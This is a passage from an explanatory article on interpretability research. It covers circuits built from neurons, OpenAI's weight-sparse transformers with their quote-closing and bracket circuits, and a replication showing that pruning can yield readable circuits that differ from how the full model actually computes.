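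Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers, across most of the model. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

These results are encouraging for reading a neuron's output weights. A neuron always writes along the same direction, scaled by its activation, so if that direction has one meaning, the meaning is the same on every input. The input weights are harder to read, because they must let the "John" neuron respond to both password cracking and the Gospels.

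Readable neurons would solve the problem of choosing nodes, but the neurons would still interfere with each other. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so most pairs of neurons in different layers would have a virtual weight whether or not the connection is useful. The connection from "IN" to "utions" shows that a useless connection can appear even when the meaning of both ends is obvious.

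Researchers who build circuits from neurons still use inputs to choose the edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give circuits as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features. The researchers traced these circuits with gradients, which they had to calculate on particular prompts.

Weights may be enough to answer the narrower question of what further training changed in a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare a model's neurons before and after further training, and build auditing methods that find the newly trained behaviour from the weights. This is easier than reading a whole model because the original model serves as a baseline.

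### Training a model to have few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models in which most weights are zero, instead of separating useful weights from useless ones after training. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many places.

The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the share they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, compared with one in four in the sparse model from the study of Lean proofs.

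The nodes of these circuits correspond to single rows and columns of weight matrices. A node can be a neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single non-zero weight. A circuit in which one neuron reads from one coordinate and writes to another therefore has three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges.

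To isolate a circuit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes that kept both the loss and the circuit small. They used mean ablation, averaging over the training data. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

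At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model with the same overall loss on Python code. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

**Closing a string.** Python allows strings in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

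1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, so it carries a positive or negative number to the last token.
4. A positive number raises the logit for a double mark, and a negative number raises the logit for a single mark.

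The circuit combines both definitions. Its edges are weights of the model, and Gao and colleagues can say what each one does. But the prompts, the target loss and the choice of ablation determine which weights belong to it. (The head's attention to the opening mark is still an activation, so even here the weights don't fix how much information the head moves.)

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any task data. They haven't shown this, since they used the task to find the circuit. Some of its nodes also have other meanings elsewhere in the training data.

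Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. With two open brackets among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, but among 40 tokens it is only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and the unpruned model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence than a low task loss because it shows that the circuit describes something the whole model does.

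For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between their activations, so that the sparse model could help explain the dense one. These results are preliminary.

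### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

A replication in February 2026 confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these circuits look interpretable, but it also found that pruning can produce a readable circuit that works differently from the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites this result as a warning against judging circuits only by their size and task loss.

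The replication used sparse models trained on simple stories, and four of its experiments revealed problems:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher changed a pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy and only about 30 nodes. The normal task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit works anyway because it kept only value nodes that are nearly silent on everything except names.
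- **Changed roles.** One node is positive on men's names in the full model but negative on women's names in the pruned circuit. Someone who interpreted the node from the circuit would be wrong about the model.
- **Wrong generalisation.** Given "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the model should predict "her". The prompts used for pruning always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of their circuits were almost always wrong on these new prompts.

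The last experiment is the most damaging because it includes a case where the full model and the circuit make opposite predictions. The search rewarded right answers on the pruning prompts, so it did not favor the model's own method over the shortcut.

Layer normalisation makes this kind of mistake easier. Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 in the direction of the right word, and normalisation divides the total by a spread of 5, which gives 2. If pruning keeps two of the nodes and the spread falls to 1, the result is still 2. The two nodes seem enough only because normalisation magnifies them. When the researcher fixed the divisors at their full-model values, the circuits became much larger. Generalisation to the new prompts improved in the larger of two models but got worse in the smaller one, so fixing the divisors doesn't fully solve the problem.

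The objection applies to the pruning method, not to training with sparse weights. The replication also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values, so some of its failures may not apply to their circuits. The prediction about long lists independently supports their account of the bracket circuit. The comparison of circuit sizes is more vulnerable to the objection because it depends entirely on the results of pruning.

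One reply is to make the ablation test stricter. If two nodes outside a circuit contribute 3 and −3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the result by 3. A search that always removes everything outside the circuit can therefore find a circuit that passes only because such contributions cancel. Goodfire's parameter decomposition method splits a model's weights into components and requires that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. Testing random combinations, or the most damaging ones, makes it harder for a circuit to pass by accident.

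*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) changes the pruning method in other ways and applies it to a vision transformer. Its circuits have to match the full model's decision, even when that decision is wrong. Normalisation must divide by at least as much as it does in the full model on the same image. In the example above, the two nodes would then contribute 2/5 = 0.4 instead of 2. With this method, the study finds that removing weights from the transformer makes the remaining weights more modular but doesn't make the computation more modular. Sparse weights therefore don't by themselves guarantee simpler circuits, though OpenAI's models may behave differently because they were also sparse during training.
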